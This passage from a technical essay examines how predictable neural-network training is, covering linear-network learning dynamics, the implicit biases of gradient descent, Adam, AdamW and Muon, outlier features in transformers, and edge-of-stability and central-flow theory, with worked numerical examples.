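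The points between the months or days may not mean anything either. Weekdays form a ring in the same model, but the model seems to use it as seven separate states. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the model's activity around this ring in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. When they gave the model sentences with clock times, 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the ring, so the model doesn't seem to place Monday evening part of the way from Monday to Tuesday. In excerpts from the web, the activity clustered around the seven days and left the space between them empty.

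### Sudden learning on a timetable

The derivation for the months gives the arrangement that training ends with, but not when it appears. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated the timing for deep linear networks, whose units only multiply and add, without setting negative sums to zero. With one hidden layer, the output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the two tables of weights. A single table could compute the same output, but training two by gradient descent produces the long plateaus and sudden improvements familiar from ordinary networks.

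The calculation starts from the correlations between inputs and desired outputs. Singular value decomposition, the factorisation into UΣVᵀ discussed earlier with Muon, splits these correlations into patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. If the data describes living things, a strong mode might distinguish plants from animals and a weaker one birds from fish.

Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the weights start small and aligned so that the modes don't interfere. Let u be the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far. It is the product of the mode's weight in the first layer and its weight in the second. If these two weights start equal, u changes according to

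τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t counts passes through the data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The factor s − u is the part still to be learned. The factor u is there because the gradient for each layer's weight is proportional to the weight in the other layer. While both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. As they grow they speed each other up, until u approaches s and learning stops.

If u starts at u₀, the network has learned half of the mode at time

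t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 reaches the half-way point at (τ/6) ln 2999, or about 1.33τ. A mode of strength 1 reaches it at (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ. If the learning rate is 0.001, these times are about 1,330 and 3,450 passes through the data. The full solution gives the share learned at any other time:

| Time | Mode of strength 3 | Mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
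| 0.5τ | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1τ | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% |
| 3τ | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 4τ | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 5τ | over 99.9% | 96% |

Someone who tested the network only on the weaker distinction would see almost no progress until 2τ, then most of the learning between 2τ and 4τ. Smaller starting weights make the contrast sharper. With u₀ at one millionth, the weaker mode takes twice as long to reach the half-way point, about 6.91τ, but still goes from 10% to 90% in about 2.2τ. Before training began, anyone who knew the correlations in the data, the starting weights and the learning rate could have calculated when this sudden learning would happen and how long it would take.

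The formula also holds roughly when some of its assumptions are relaxed. Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks whose small random starting weights were not neatly aligned, and the learning curves stayed reasonably close to the calculated ones, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. A nonlinear network trained on the same task behaved similarly, but they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

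Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that such solvable cases belong to an emerging science of training. They point out that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. But they acknowledge that no unified theory yet exists for networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights. This matters for predicting abilities because a linear network can't even multiply two of its inputs together, so we can't use its formula to work out when a language model will learn multiplication.

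### Regularities in the last and first layers

Simon and colleagues also review two regularities in nonlinear networks. One is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 in networks that classify inputs, such as photographs of animals. Late in training, the last hidden layer's activity for all the examples of a class gathers tightly around the average for that class. These averages end up equally far apart, so three classes' averages form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.

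Later theorists showed that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss when there is a little weight decay, so one can predict it without looking at the photographs. For the same reason, it is not very informative. In a fully collapsed network, cats are as far from dogs as from lorries.

*Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) derives a similar arrangement for the output weights of language models. This arrangement should appear among words that are interchangeable in the data, and the paper tests this on kitchen words such as "fork", "plate" and "cup". For weekdays, which have an order, the theory instead predicts the circulant pattern.

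The matrix W₁ᵀW₁ measures how strongly a network's first layer responds to each combination of inputs. According to the neural feature ansatz, this matrix is proportional to the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. The gradient measures how much the output would change if, say, one pixel became slightly brighter. So if changing a pixel never affects the output, the first layer should ignore that pixel.

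Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact", though it often predicts the most important directions in the first layer very accurately. Its more basic limitation as a forecast is that calculating the gradients requires the trained network, or at least advance knowledge of the function the network will learn.

### Does the theory survive Adam?

Most of these derivations assume gradient descent or consider only the final solution, whereas large models are trained with Adam-style optimisers or Muon. In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) tested a theory of this kind under Adam.

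Their theory covers two inputs whose representations start close together. It treats the network as a smooth map from input to representation, followed by a smooth map from representation to output, and assumes that the network is flexible enough for its architecture not to matter much. The architecture enters only through two effective learning rates, one for each map, which the researchers fit to a training run. They can then predict how far apart the two representations will end up. With small starting weights, the prediction is

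(final distance)² = c × (distance between the inputs) × (distance between the desired outputs)

where c depends on the ratio of the two learning rates. Two inputs with the same desired output should merge, since the distance between their outputs is zero. With large starting weights, the representations are far apart from the beginning, and the final distance depends mostly on the random start.

With gradient descent, the theory matched the course of learning on two data points in networks with many different architectures. It also predicted the final structure that a 20-layer network learned for XOR, a task with four possible inputs, each a pair of binary digits, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one digit is 1. In that network, the inputs with the same answer merged. In a two-layer network, only one of the two pairs of inputs merged, so the assumption of a flexible network matters.

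The predictions were less accurate for handwritten digits. Across pairs of images, the correlation between predicted and measured distances was 0.70, and it fell to 0.51 when Van Rossem and Saxe left out pairs showing the same digit. They averaged the measured distances over 50 training runs, so this tested predictions of the typical arrangement, not of the arrangement in any one network. Because the theory treats each pair separately, it can produce distances that no set of points could have, so they also had to adjust the predictions with a method they call "somewhat arbitrary".

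When Van Rossem and Saxe switched to Adam, their theory no longer fitted the course of learning well, especially early on, but most of its predictions about the final structure still held. In the 20-layer network, the representations of inputs with the same answer merged again, and the representations of the handwritten digits still resembled the prediction. This is probably because moving two representations together helps the network give them the same output, whichever rule sets the size of the steps. These were small tasks, and Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets, so we can't yet use it to predict whether changing the optimiser would also affect a language model's course of learning much more than its final structure.

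## What Adam and AdamW add to what is learned

Adam changed little of the final structure in van Rossem and Saxe's tasks, but the optimiser can matter more when many different networks fit the training data equally well. It then helps determine which of them training reaches, and its tendency to reach some rather than others is called its implicit bias. Researchers can sometimes calculate this bias before training a simple network, but with larger networks they have more often noticed an effect and then looked for its cause.

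### Choosing between solutions that fit equally well

A classifier with two weights, trained on two points, is enough to show the effect. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The training points are (3, 1), labelled "yes", and (−3, −1), labelled "no". The weights (3, 1) classify both points correctly, as do (1, 1) and infinitely many others.

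With the usual classification loss, the weights keep growing even after the classifier gets both answers right, because larger weights make it more confident and reduce the loss further. The answers depend only on the ratio of the weights.

The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, so every gradient descent update changes the first weight three times as much as the second. Their ratio approaches 3 to 1, wherever they started. Adam gives both weights steps of the same size, so their ratio approaches 1 to 1. The two classifiers then classify some new points differently, such as (1, −2). The one trained with gradient descent computes 3 − 2 = 1 and outputs "yes", while the one trained with Adam computes 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs "no".

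The general rule uses the margin, which is the classifier's lowest score in favour of the right answer on any training point, divided by the size of the weights. Measures of that size include the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute weight.

| Weights | Score on (3, 1) | ℓ2 norm | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
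| (3, 1) | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3 | 3.33 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1 | 4 |

On any separable dataset, meaning one that some linear classifier gets entirely right, gradient descent ends up with a larger ℓ2 margin than Adam, and Adam ends up with a larger ℓ∞ margin. Soudry and colleagues proved this for gradient descent in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues proved it for Adam in 2024, assuming that each update uses the whole dataset, that the learning rate decays and that ε is zero. We can therefore calculate the final classifier for either optimiser from the data, without training it.

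AdamW's weight decay keeps the weights from growing without limit. At each step, the adaptive part of the update moves a weight by at most about η, and the decay shrinks it by ηλ times its value. The two are equal when the weight reaches 1/λ, so with a λ of 0.1 no weight can settle above about 10. Xie and Li (2024) proved more generally that if AdamW converges, its solution meets the standard conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the ℓ∞ norm. An L2 penalty increases whenever a weight grows in magnitude, whereas a cap has no effect on the best solution until some weight reaches it.

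### The bias depends on the settings

Training normally uses small batches rather than the whole dataset. This doesn't change the bias of SGD, which still tends to the largest ℓ2 margin, but Baek, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* that using small batches can completely change Adam's bias.

One of their datasets has four points, all with the same label: (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). The gradient from a single point is proportional to that point, so its four entries are equal in size. If Adam sees one point at a time, its average of squared gradients is the same for all four weights. Dividing by the square root of that average scales all four updates by the same factor without evening out their sizes, so Adam behaves much like gradient descent and tends to the largest ℓ2 margin. If Adam averages the gradient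 over all four points first, the entries differ in size, and it tends to the largest ℓ∞ margin.

On another dataset, Adam reached the ℓ∞ solution even when trained on one point at a time. On random data it reached neither solution, but Baek and colleagues could still use the data to calculate where it would end up, with an approximation that assumes β₂ is close to 1. The sign-based optimiser Signum keeps its ℓ∞ bias at any batch size if it averages gradients over enough steps.

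Adam's bias also depends on how the learning rate changes during training. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study learning rates proportional to tᵅ, where t is time and α is zero for a constant rate. Their networks have L layers and no added constants, so doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2 to the power L. If α is below 1/L − 1, Adam tends to a large ℓ∞ margin. This bias persists for α between 1/L − 1 and 1/L − ½, at least if the gradient settles into a fixed direction with no zero entries. If α is above 1/L − ½, they prove that for networks without a nonlinearity no norm describes Adam's bias in every run. For three layers the two thresholds are about −0.67 and −0.17, so a constant learning rate is above both.

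With a constant learning rate, the loss falls so quickly that new gradients soon become tiny compared with the old ones still in Adam's running average of squares. Each weight's average then depends almost entirely on its early gradients, so the weights' relative step sizes stop changing. Because these relative sizes depend on the starting weights, two runs on the same data can end with different classifiers. Predicting the classifier therefore requires knowing the starting weights and the early part of the run, as well as the data and the optimiser's formula.

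All of these results describe the limit in which the loss approaches zero. In one experiment with images of digits, Gronich and Vardi trained until the loss was 10⁻²⁰. The loss in language model pretraining never comes close to zero, because the same words can continue in different ways. Open-1B, for example, ended with a loss of 2.58. So we can't use the theorems to predict which solution AdamW will find for a language model, but they are a reason not to assume that Adam has one fixed preference.

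### One feature or two

These results concern which classifier training produces, not which features any hidden units encode. Vasudeva and colleagues used the data and the optimiser together to derive which features a small network learns. Their network is the example from the start, in which each hidden unit has two weights and is active only when its weighted sum is positive.

The data form three round clusters on a plane. In one version, the points labelled −1 form one cluster on the left, centred on (−0.375, 0), and the points labelled +1 form two on the right, centred on (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1. A vertical line separates the labels fairly well, so a network can do well using only the first coordinate. The best possible boundary bends around the left-hand cluster, so it depends on both coordinates.

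Each hidden unit has a fixed output weight that makes it count for or against the label +1. Vasudeva and colleagues proved which direction the units' input weights point in after long training, comparing gradient descent with a simplified version of Adam. This version sets β₁ and β₂ to zero, so each step uses only the sign of the current gradient.

| Hidden unit | Direction under gradient descent | Direction under sign-based Adam |
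|---|---|---|
| Counts for +1, starts pointing upwards | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Counts for +1, starts pointing downwards | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Counts against +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

With gradient descent, no unit ends up responding to the second coordinate, so the network encodes only whether a point is to the right or left. With sign-based Adam, about half of the units that push the output towards +1 also respond to how far the point is above the centre, and the other half to how far it is below.

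The difference comes from a small push that the sign step enlarges. For example, a unit that counts for +1 and points 10 degrees above the horizontal is active for almost every point in the two right-hand clusters. The upper cluster pushes its weights up and the lower one pushes them down. These pushes nearly cancel, but the unit is inactive for slightly more of the lower cluster, so a weak upward push remains. For this unit, the paper's formula for the average gradient gives a push of about 0.112 to the right and 0.0036 upwards.

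Gradient descent moves the weights in those proportions, at only 1.8 degrees above the horizontal. This is flatter than the unit's current 10 degrees, so the unit turns towards the horizontal. Sign-based Adam moves both weights by the same amount, at 45 degrees, so the unit turns upwards. For a unit that counts against +1, the vertical push opposes whatever tilt it has. The sign step overshoots each time, so the tilt alternates between up and down, and the average direction is horizontal.

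Here a forecaster can predict whether the network will encode the second coordinate from the data and the optimiser together, but not from the data alone. The two together also let the forecaster predict roughly what share of units will point each way. Which units point up depends on the random starting weights, and therefore on the seed.

The proof assumes unlimited data, two inputs, well-separated clusters and a version of Adam without running averages. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 5,000 points, using running averages and the usual loss, Adam still learned a bent boundary and gradient descent still learned a straight one. But the extra feature raised accuracy on new points by only 0.32 percentage points, or by about 0.6 when the two right-hand clusters were closer together.

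### Shortcuts in the training data

An extra feature matters much more when the simplest one stops predicting the right answer. Datasets often contain a spurious feature, which correlates with the right answer in training but isn't what the task is about. Vasudeva and colleagues expected SGD to rely on spurious features more than Adam does, based on the result on clusters.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits with a small coloured patch in one corner. In training, every 0 had a red patch and every 1 or 2 had a green one. In the test they swapped the colours. The network trained with SGD got 66.6% of the test images right, and the one trained with Adam got 86%. Adam also did better on four standard benchmarks for shortcuts. In one, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the background usually matches the bird.

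A harder test used images with a digit in the top half and a car or lorry in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the right answer, and the digit matched that answer 95% of the time. The researchers measured each network's accuracy on the combination of digit and vehicle it handled worst.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
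| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Both networks failed badly on the first two tests, but retraining only the last layer made both fairly accurate. Their hidden layers must therefore have already encoded much of the difference between cars and lorries, even though the networks hardly used it. As with the circle of months, knowing what a network encodes isn't enough to predict what it will do.

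The theory correctly predicted which optimiser would do better, but not by how much. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that a bias towards simple features can help when the test data resemble the training data, so Adam may not always be preferable.

### Coordinates that stand out

Researchers found one of Adam's effects in transformers before they had a theory of it. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. According to the standard theory, no position in this list should be special. If we rotated the stream, replacing each number with a mixture of all of them, and rotated the weights that read from it or write to it to match, the network would compute the same function. A feature should therefore lie in an arbitrary direction and be spread thinly over all the positions.

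Tim Dettmers found that in large models, a few coordinates instead have values up to 20 times as large as any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values.

They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the numbers' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If features lie in random directions, the numbers in the stream should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If a single number dwarfs all the others, the kurtosis is close to how many numbers there are. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activity at random.

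Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two possible explanations for the large values. The first was layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it and treats the coordinates slightly differently. The large values remained in a version that treats all coordinates alike. The second was rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which could also favour some coordinates. They ruled this out because rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, and models with rotations built in from the start trained as well as usual. The main remaining explanation was Adam, which keeps separate averages for each weight, though they stressed that they hadn't proved Adam was the cause.

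Adam is a plausible cause because it lacks rotational equivariance. An optimiser has this property if rotating the axes used to describe the weights simply rotates the whole path of training. SGD has it because its step is always a multiple of the gradient. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 3), and we rotate the axes so that the same gradient is (5, 0). SGD makes the same move in both cases, directly against the gradient. Adam's first step changes both weights equally in the original axes, which takes it about 8 degrees off the line of the gradient, but in the rotated axes it changes only the first weight and moves along that line.

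Training the same model with Adam and with SGD supports the suspicion. In a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Both versions reached the same loss, although SGD needed about 16 times as many updates.

### Rotating the optimiser

If Adam produces the large values because it keeps separate averages for each weight, then keeping the averages in different coordinates should remove those values. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) built an optimiser called OrthoAdam to do this in *From Attention to Activation*. It differs from Adam only in using a random rotation Q for each table of weights, drawn at the start and then kept fixed. At each update, OrthoAdam rotates the gradient g, computes Adam's averages and step s from the rotated gradient Qg, then rotates the step back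 and applies Qᵀs.

In short runs on a model of 130 million parameters, the kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.0 with OrthoAdam, at almost the same perplexity. SGD also gave low values, between 3 and 5, but needed eight times as much training. These models already contained a second change. Attention normally divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens, so it must attend to something even when nothing is relevant, and it often attends to the first token. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the formula so that the total could be smaller. Longer runs separate the effects of the two changes:

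| Optimiser and attention | Kurtosis at first token | Kurtosis at other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary attention | 515 | 142 | 22.9 |
| Adam, modified attention | 175 | 144 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary attention | 446 | 20 | 23.1 |
| OrthoAdam, modified attention | 10 | 7 | 22.8 |

OrthoAdam removes most of the effect at later tokens, but removing it at the first token requires both changes. Large values returned, even with OrthoAdam, when the normalisation layers had a separate adjustable scale for each coordinate.

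He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, reached a similar conclusion by keeping AdamW and replacing the network's usual normalisation layers. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 without making the loss worse. They attribute the most extreme values to an interaction between normalisation and Adam's separate step size for each parameter. Adam alone therefore doesn't explain the outliers, though changing the optimiser is one way to remove most of them.

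The choice of coordinates also affects how fast Adam learns. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) ran Adam on randomly rotated weights. Rotating all the weights together slowed the training of a small language model by 16% and of an image transformer by 96%. Rotating weights only within each layer slowed training less, and rotating only the weights that lead to the same unit did not slow it.

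Some rotations speed up training, as Maes and colleagues showed by choosing the axes from the gradients. In one of He and colleagues' tests, SOAP, an optimiser that runs AdamW in axes of this kind, improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80 and reduced kurtosis from 61 to 5.

The standard theory of the transformer was right about which functions the network can compute, but it left out the optimiser. One could have expected from Adam's formula that the coordinates would be unequal, but no known calculation gives the number of outliers or which coordinates they will occupy.

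### Shampoo and Muon

Shampoo, like Muon, treats a table of weights as a whole, and it takes some account of how the weights affect each other. Gradient descent changes each weight as if the others stayed fixed, so the combined change often overshoots. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) suggest that this overshooting scatters the representations over more directions than the task needs. Shampoo's representations should therefore occupy fewer directions and leave more room for later tasks.

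They tested this by training small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo from the same initial weights. The networks trained with Shampoo did learn representations that occupied fewer directions, and they forgot less of the earlier tasks. In another test, a network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it still recognised some of the earlier digits.

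Researchers compare the number of directions using the effective rank. They collect the activity for many inputs into one table and find what share q of its total squared strength lies along each direction. The effective rank is e raised to the power −Σ q ln q. It is 4 when four directions have equal shares, but about 1.2 when one of them has 97% and the others have 1% each.

Muon raises the effective rank. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 16.0 across the layers of a language model trained with Muon, against 11.1 with Adam. For an image transformer, the averages were 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam.

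This contrast is surprising because the two update rules are closely related. Shampoo multiplies the gradient matrix G by (GGᵀ)^(−1/4) on the left and (GᵀG)^(−1/4) on the right. If it built these two correction matrices from the current gradient alone, the result would be exactly UVᵀ, the update that Muon approximates. In practice it builds them from many past gradients, which might explain the opposite results. The tasks might also explain them, since one team trained small networks on a sequence of digit problems and the other trained transformers on web text and a million photographs. We therefore can't predict whether an optimiser will spread the representations out or compress them just from knowing that it treats the weights as a table.

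Ruan and colleagues also found that Muon's models handled typing errors better and, on average, damaged images. They also adapted better to new tasks, even when all the models were trained on those tasks with Adam. The researchers then proved, for a one-layer classifier, that Muon gives a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than Adam at the same loss. In that classifier, related classes share a component, as breeds of dog might, and this component dominates the gradient. Muon reduces its dominance by giving every direction equal strength.

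### Different coordinates or different abilities?

The large coordinates in the residual stream mostly reflect how the network represents its features. Models with and without them predict text equally well, but the difference matters when a model is compressed by rounding its weights. Kaul and colleagues rounded each weight to 4 bits in two models with 1.4 billion parameters. The ordinary model's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578, which made it useless. The perplexity of the model with OrthoAdam and modified attention rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

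The optimiser can also affect which facts a model learns. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts that appeared with very unequal frequencies. Muon and Adam both did well on the common facts, but Muon did better on the rare ones. A table of weights can store a fact by linking the direction that represents "the United Nations headquarters is located in" to the direction that represents "New York City". Common facts produce the strongest directions in the gradient. Muon evens out these strengths, so rare facts get a larger share of each update. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a one-layer model, Muon learns rare and common facts at a similar rate, while whether Adam does so depends on how the network represents the facts.

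They also tried Muon on different parts of a language model with 160 million parameters. After 10,000 updates, the loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for the parts thought to store facts, which are the feed-forward layers and the weights that determine what attention passes on, gave almost all of the benefit, with a loss of 3.59. Using it only for the weights that determine which tokens attention draws from gave a loss of 3.89.

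These experiments leave it unclear whether networks trained with Muon learn different abilities or just learn the same ones sooner. Ruan and colleagues compared the optimisers after the same amount of training rather than at the same final loss, so some of Muon's advantage on damaged text may come from its having produced a better model overall. With longer training, Adam might also catch up on the rare facts. The shortcut experiments are better evidence of a lasting difference, because the networks fitted the training data about equally well but still behaved differently on new images.

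The language models were also small by current standards, with at most 354 million parameters in Ruan and colleagues' experiments and 700 million in Wang and colleagues'. A developer who switches a much larger model from AdamW to Muon might reasonably expect it to learn rare facts from fewer examples. But the developer couldn't predict from these results whether it would gain an ability that an AdamW model with the same loss would lack.

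## Whether many small updates average out or amplify chance

The many small, unplanned updates of premise 2 don't by themselves make the result of training hard to predict. If someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the share of heads will almost certainly lie between 48% and 52%, because the chance results average out. But the slightest draught can decide which way a pencil balanced on its point falls. Training averages out chance in some respects, like the coin tosses, and amplifies it in others, like the pencil.

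### The size of an update

Each Pythia model went through 143,000 updates. Open-1B went through 80,957, each using about 4.9 million tokens. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) describes a smaller run, in which AdamW trained a language model with 51 million parameters for 10,000 updates, with 128 passages in each batch and a peak learning rate of 0.001.

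A common rule sets the typical size of a starting weight to 1 divided by the square root of the number of inputs to its unit. For a unit with 512 inputs, the width of Xu's model, that is about 0.044. AdamW changes a weight by at most about one learning rate per update, which here is about 2% of a typical starting weight. If the gradient were pure noise, AdamW's running average of the gradient would reduce the typical step to about 23% of that maximum, or 0.5% of the weight.

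Random steps largely cancel, so 10,000 of them typically move a network's weight only about 100 times as far as one does. Suppose each update combines a random move of size 1 with a steady push of 0.05. After 100 updates, the random moves add up to about 10 and the steady push to 5, so the random part is still larger. After 10,000 updates, the figures are about 100 and 500. Larger batches also average out noise, and a batch four times as large halves its typical size.

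Xu concludes that AdamW accumulates a weak but consistent signal, which would be a steady push of this kind. In every layer and with both seeds, one direction accounted for about 80% of the squared distance from the starting weights, summed over the run, although gradients from single batches looked like noise relative to that direction. The 80% figure is poor evidence for a consistent signal. With millions of weights, a path made entirely of independent random steps would give 8/π², or 81%, because all the later positions include the same early steps.

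The calculation with the steady push also assumes that the random moves don't change the push. In a real network, each random move changes the weights, and the next gradient depends on the weights. Chance therefore averages out only if later gradients don't amplify its effects.

### Smooth approximations to training

If the steps are small enough, gradient descent follows almost the same path as gradient flow, a smooth curve that heads downhill at every moment:

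dw/dt = −η ∇L(w)

Here w is all the weights together, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and one unit of time corresponds to one update. Mathematicians can prove only that the gap between the two paths grows no faster than exponentially, which would allow it to become enormous. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) points out that in practice the gap stays small as long as training is stable, and that nobody has explained why.

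Batches add noise, which researchers often model with a stochastic differential equation, a smooth flow with continual random jolts. This explains a rule that engineers use for SGD. Two updates on batches with gradients g₁ and g₂ change the weights by

−ηg₁ − ηg₂ = −2η × (g₁ + g₂)/2

which is the same as one update with twice the learning rate on the two batches combined, provided that the gradient hardly changes in between. So doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, and halving the number of updates, leaves the path nearly the same. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, Simon and colleagues cite a version of the theory in which the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

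A stochastic equation gives the probabilities of the different paths training could take, but it doesn't predict which path a single run will follow. The probabilities are also hard to calculate for a real network. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, stress that the noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes as the weights change. The formulas physicists use for a gas at a steady temperature may therefore not apply.

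Chance can also average out across the units of a network. The starting weights are random, but as a layer gets wider, each unit's random contribution matters less to the total. There are two main ways to take the width to infinity. If the last layer's output is divided by the square root of the width, the hidden representations barely change during training. Theorists can then calculate what the network will learn, but they leave out how it learns features. If the output is divided by the width itself, the weights have to move further to compensate, and the units do learn features. The theory then describes how the whole population of units shifts, without following each one. Similarly, Vasudeva and colleagues could predict roughly what share of hidden units would point upwards, but not which ones.

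The second limit has proved useful in practice because its scaling lets engineers find a good learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one. Many theorists believe more generally that real networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

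### The edge of stability

Gradient flow stops being a good approximation when the curvature of the loss becomes too high for the learning rate η. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. For a single weight x with loss ½Sx², the curvature is S and the gradient is Sx, so each update multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and x grows more than a hundredfold in 50 updates. The weight diverges when S exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

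The curvature of a real network differs from one direction to another, and researchers call the largest value the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) studied networks trained on the whole dataset at every update. The sharpness typically rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there. So even in a network with many thousands of weights, we can predict the sharpness for much of the run from the learning rate alone. There is still no general explanation of why the sharpness rises.

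Training doesn't blow up at the boundary because the oscillations themselves reduce the sharpness. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives an example with only two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½(y + x)x² − 0.01(x + y)

When x is zero, the curvature in the x direction is y. The gradient for y is ½x² − 0.01, which is negative while x stays near zero, so y slowly rises and the curvature rises with it. With a learning rate of 0.3, the boundary is at 6.67. Once y passes it, x swings from side to side by larger and larger amounts. When x² exceeds 0.02, the gradient for y becomes positive, and y falls again.

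Over a long stretch at the boundary, y changes little overall, so the average of x² must be close to 0.02. We can work this out without knowing the value of x at any particular update.

### Central flows

Cohen and colleagues turned this balance into an equation for the average path of a whole network, which they call the central flow:

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ² ∇S(w)]

The new term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness S, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillations. Below the boundary σ² is zero, which leaves ordinary gradient flow. If one direction is at the boundary and the sharpness would otherwise keep rising, only one value of σ² holds it in place:

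σ² = −2 (∇S · ∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator measures how fast training would otherwise raise the sharpness, and the denominator measures how effectively the oscillations reduce it. A more general version covers several oscillating directions at once.

In one test, the researchers trained an image transformer on small photographs with a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 updates, and from about update 3,600 the weights oscillated in two directions. The central flow stayed close to the real path throughout, while gradient flow drifted away. When the weights oscillate in several directions, their detailed motion is often chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until nobody can predict it. The average path was still predictable, because the oscillations affected it only through their average size.

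Cohen and colleagues derived the equation informally. Berthier has since given a more systematic derivation, which separates the rapid oscillation, the slower rise and fall of the sharpness, and the still slower drift of the weights. If the drift takes about 10,000 updates, the rise and fall takes about 100. Berthier describes the results as well-supported conjectures, not theorems, and notes that the central flow fails in some artificial examples.

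Cohen and colleagues' equations covered gradient descent and RMSProp but not Adam. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extended them to Adam and AdamW. For Adam, the boundary applies to the sharpness after rescaling each weight as Adam does. With β₁ = 0.9, this boundary is 38/η instead of 2/η. On three small image networks trained with Adam, the new flows stayed about 6 to 30 times closer to the real path than the usual smooth approximation did.

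These flows aren't yet useful for forecasting. Regis and Chewi started the flows from the weights of a real run, at most 1,000 updates before the run reached the boundary, and followed it for up to 4,000 updates in all. Computing the flows also takes more work than the training they describe. The theory covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every update, which in this case was 5,000 images.

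With small batches, the boundary applies to batch sharpness, which is roughly the curvature of the loss on one batch in the direction of that batch's gradient. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) defines this quantity and proves that SGD becomes unstable if it goes too far above 2/η. In an experiment in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), where 2/η was 200, batches of 100 examples gave a batch sharpness of about 183. The ordinary sharpness settled at about 200 with those batches, compared with 208 when every update used the whole dataset. No one has yet derived a central flow for AdamW with random batches, the setup developers use to train most language models.

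### How a difference of one millionth can decide the outcome

Small differences don't always average out, even without any noise. A simple example is the equation

x′ = x − x³

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. This is gradient flow on the loss ¼x⁴ − ½x², which has a minimum at −1, another at 1 and a ridge between them at 0.

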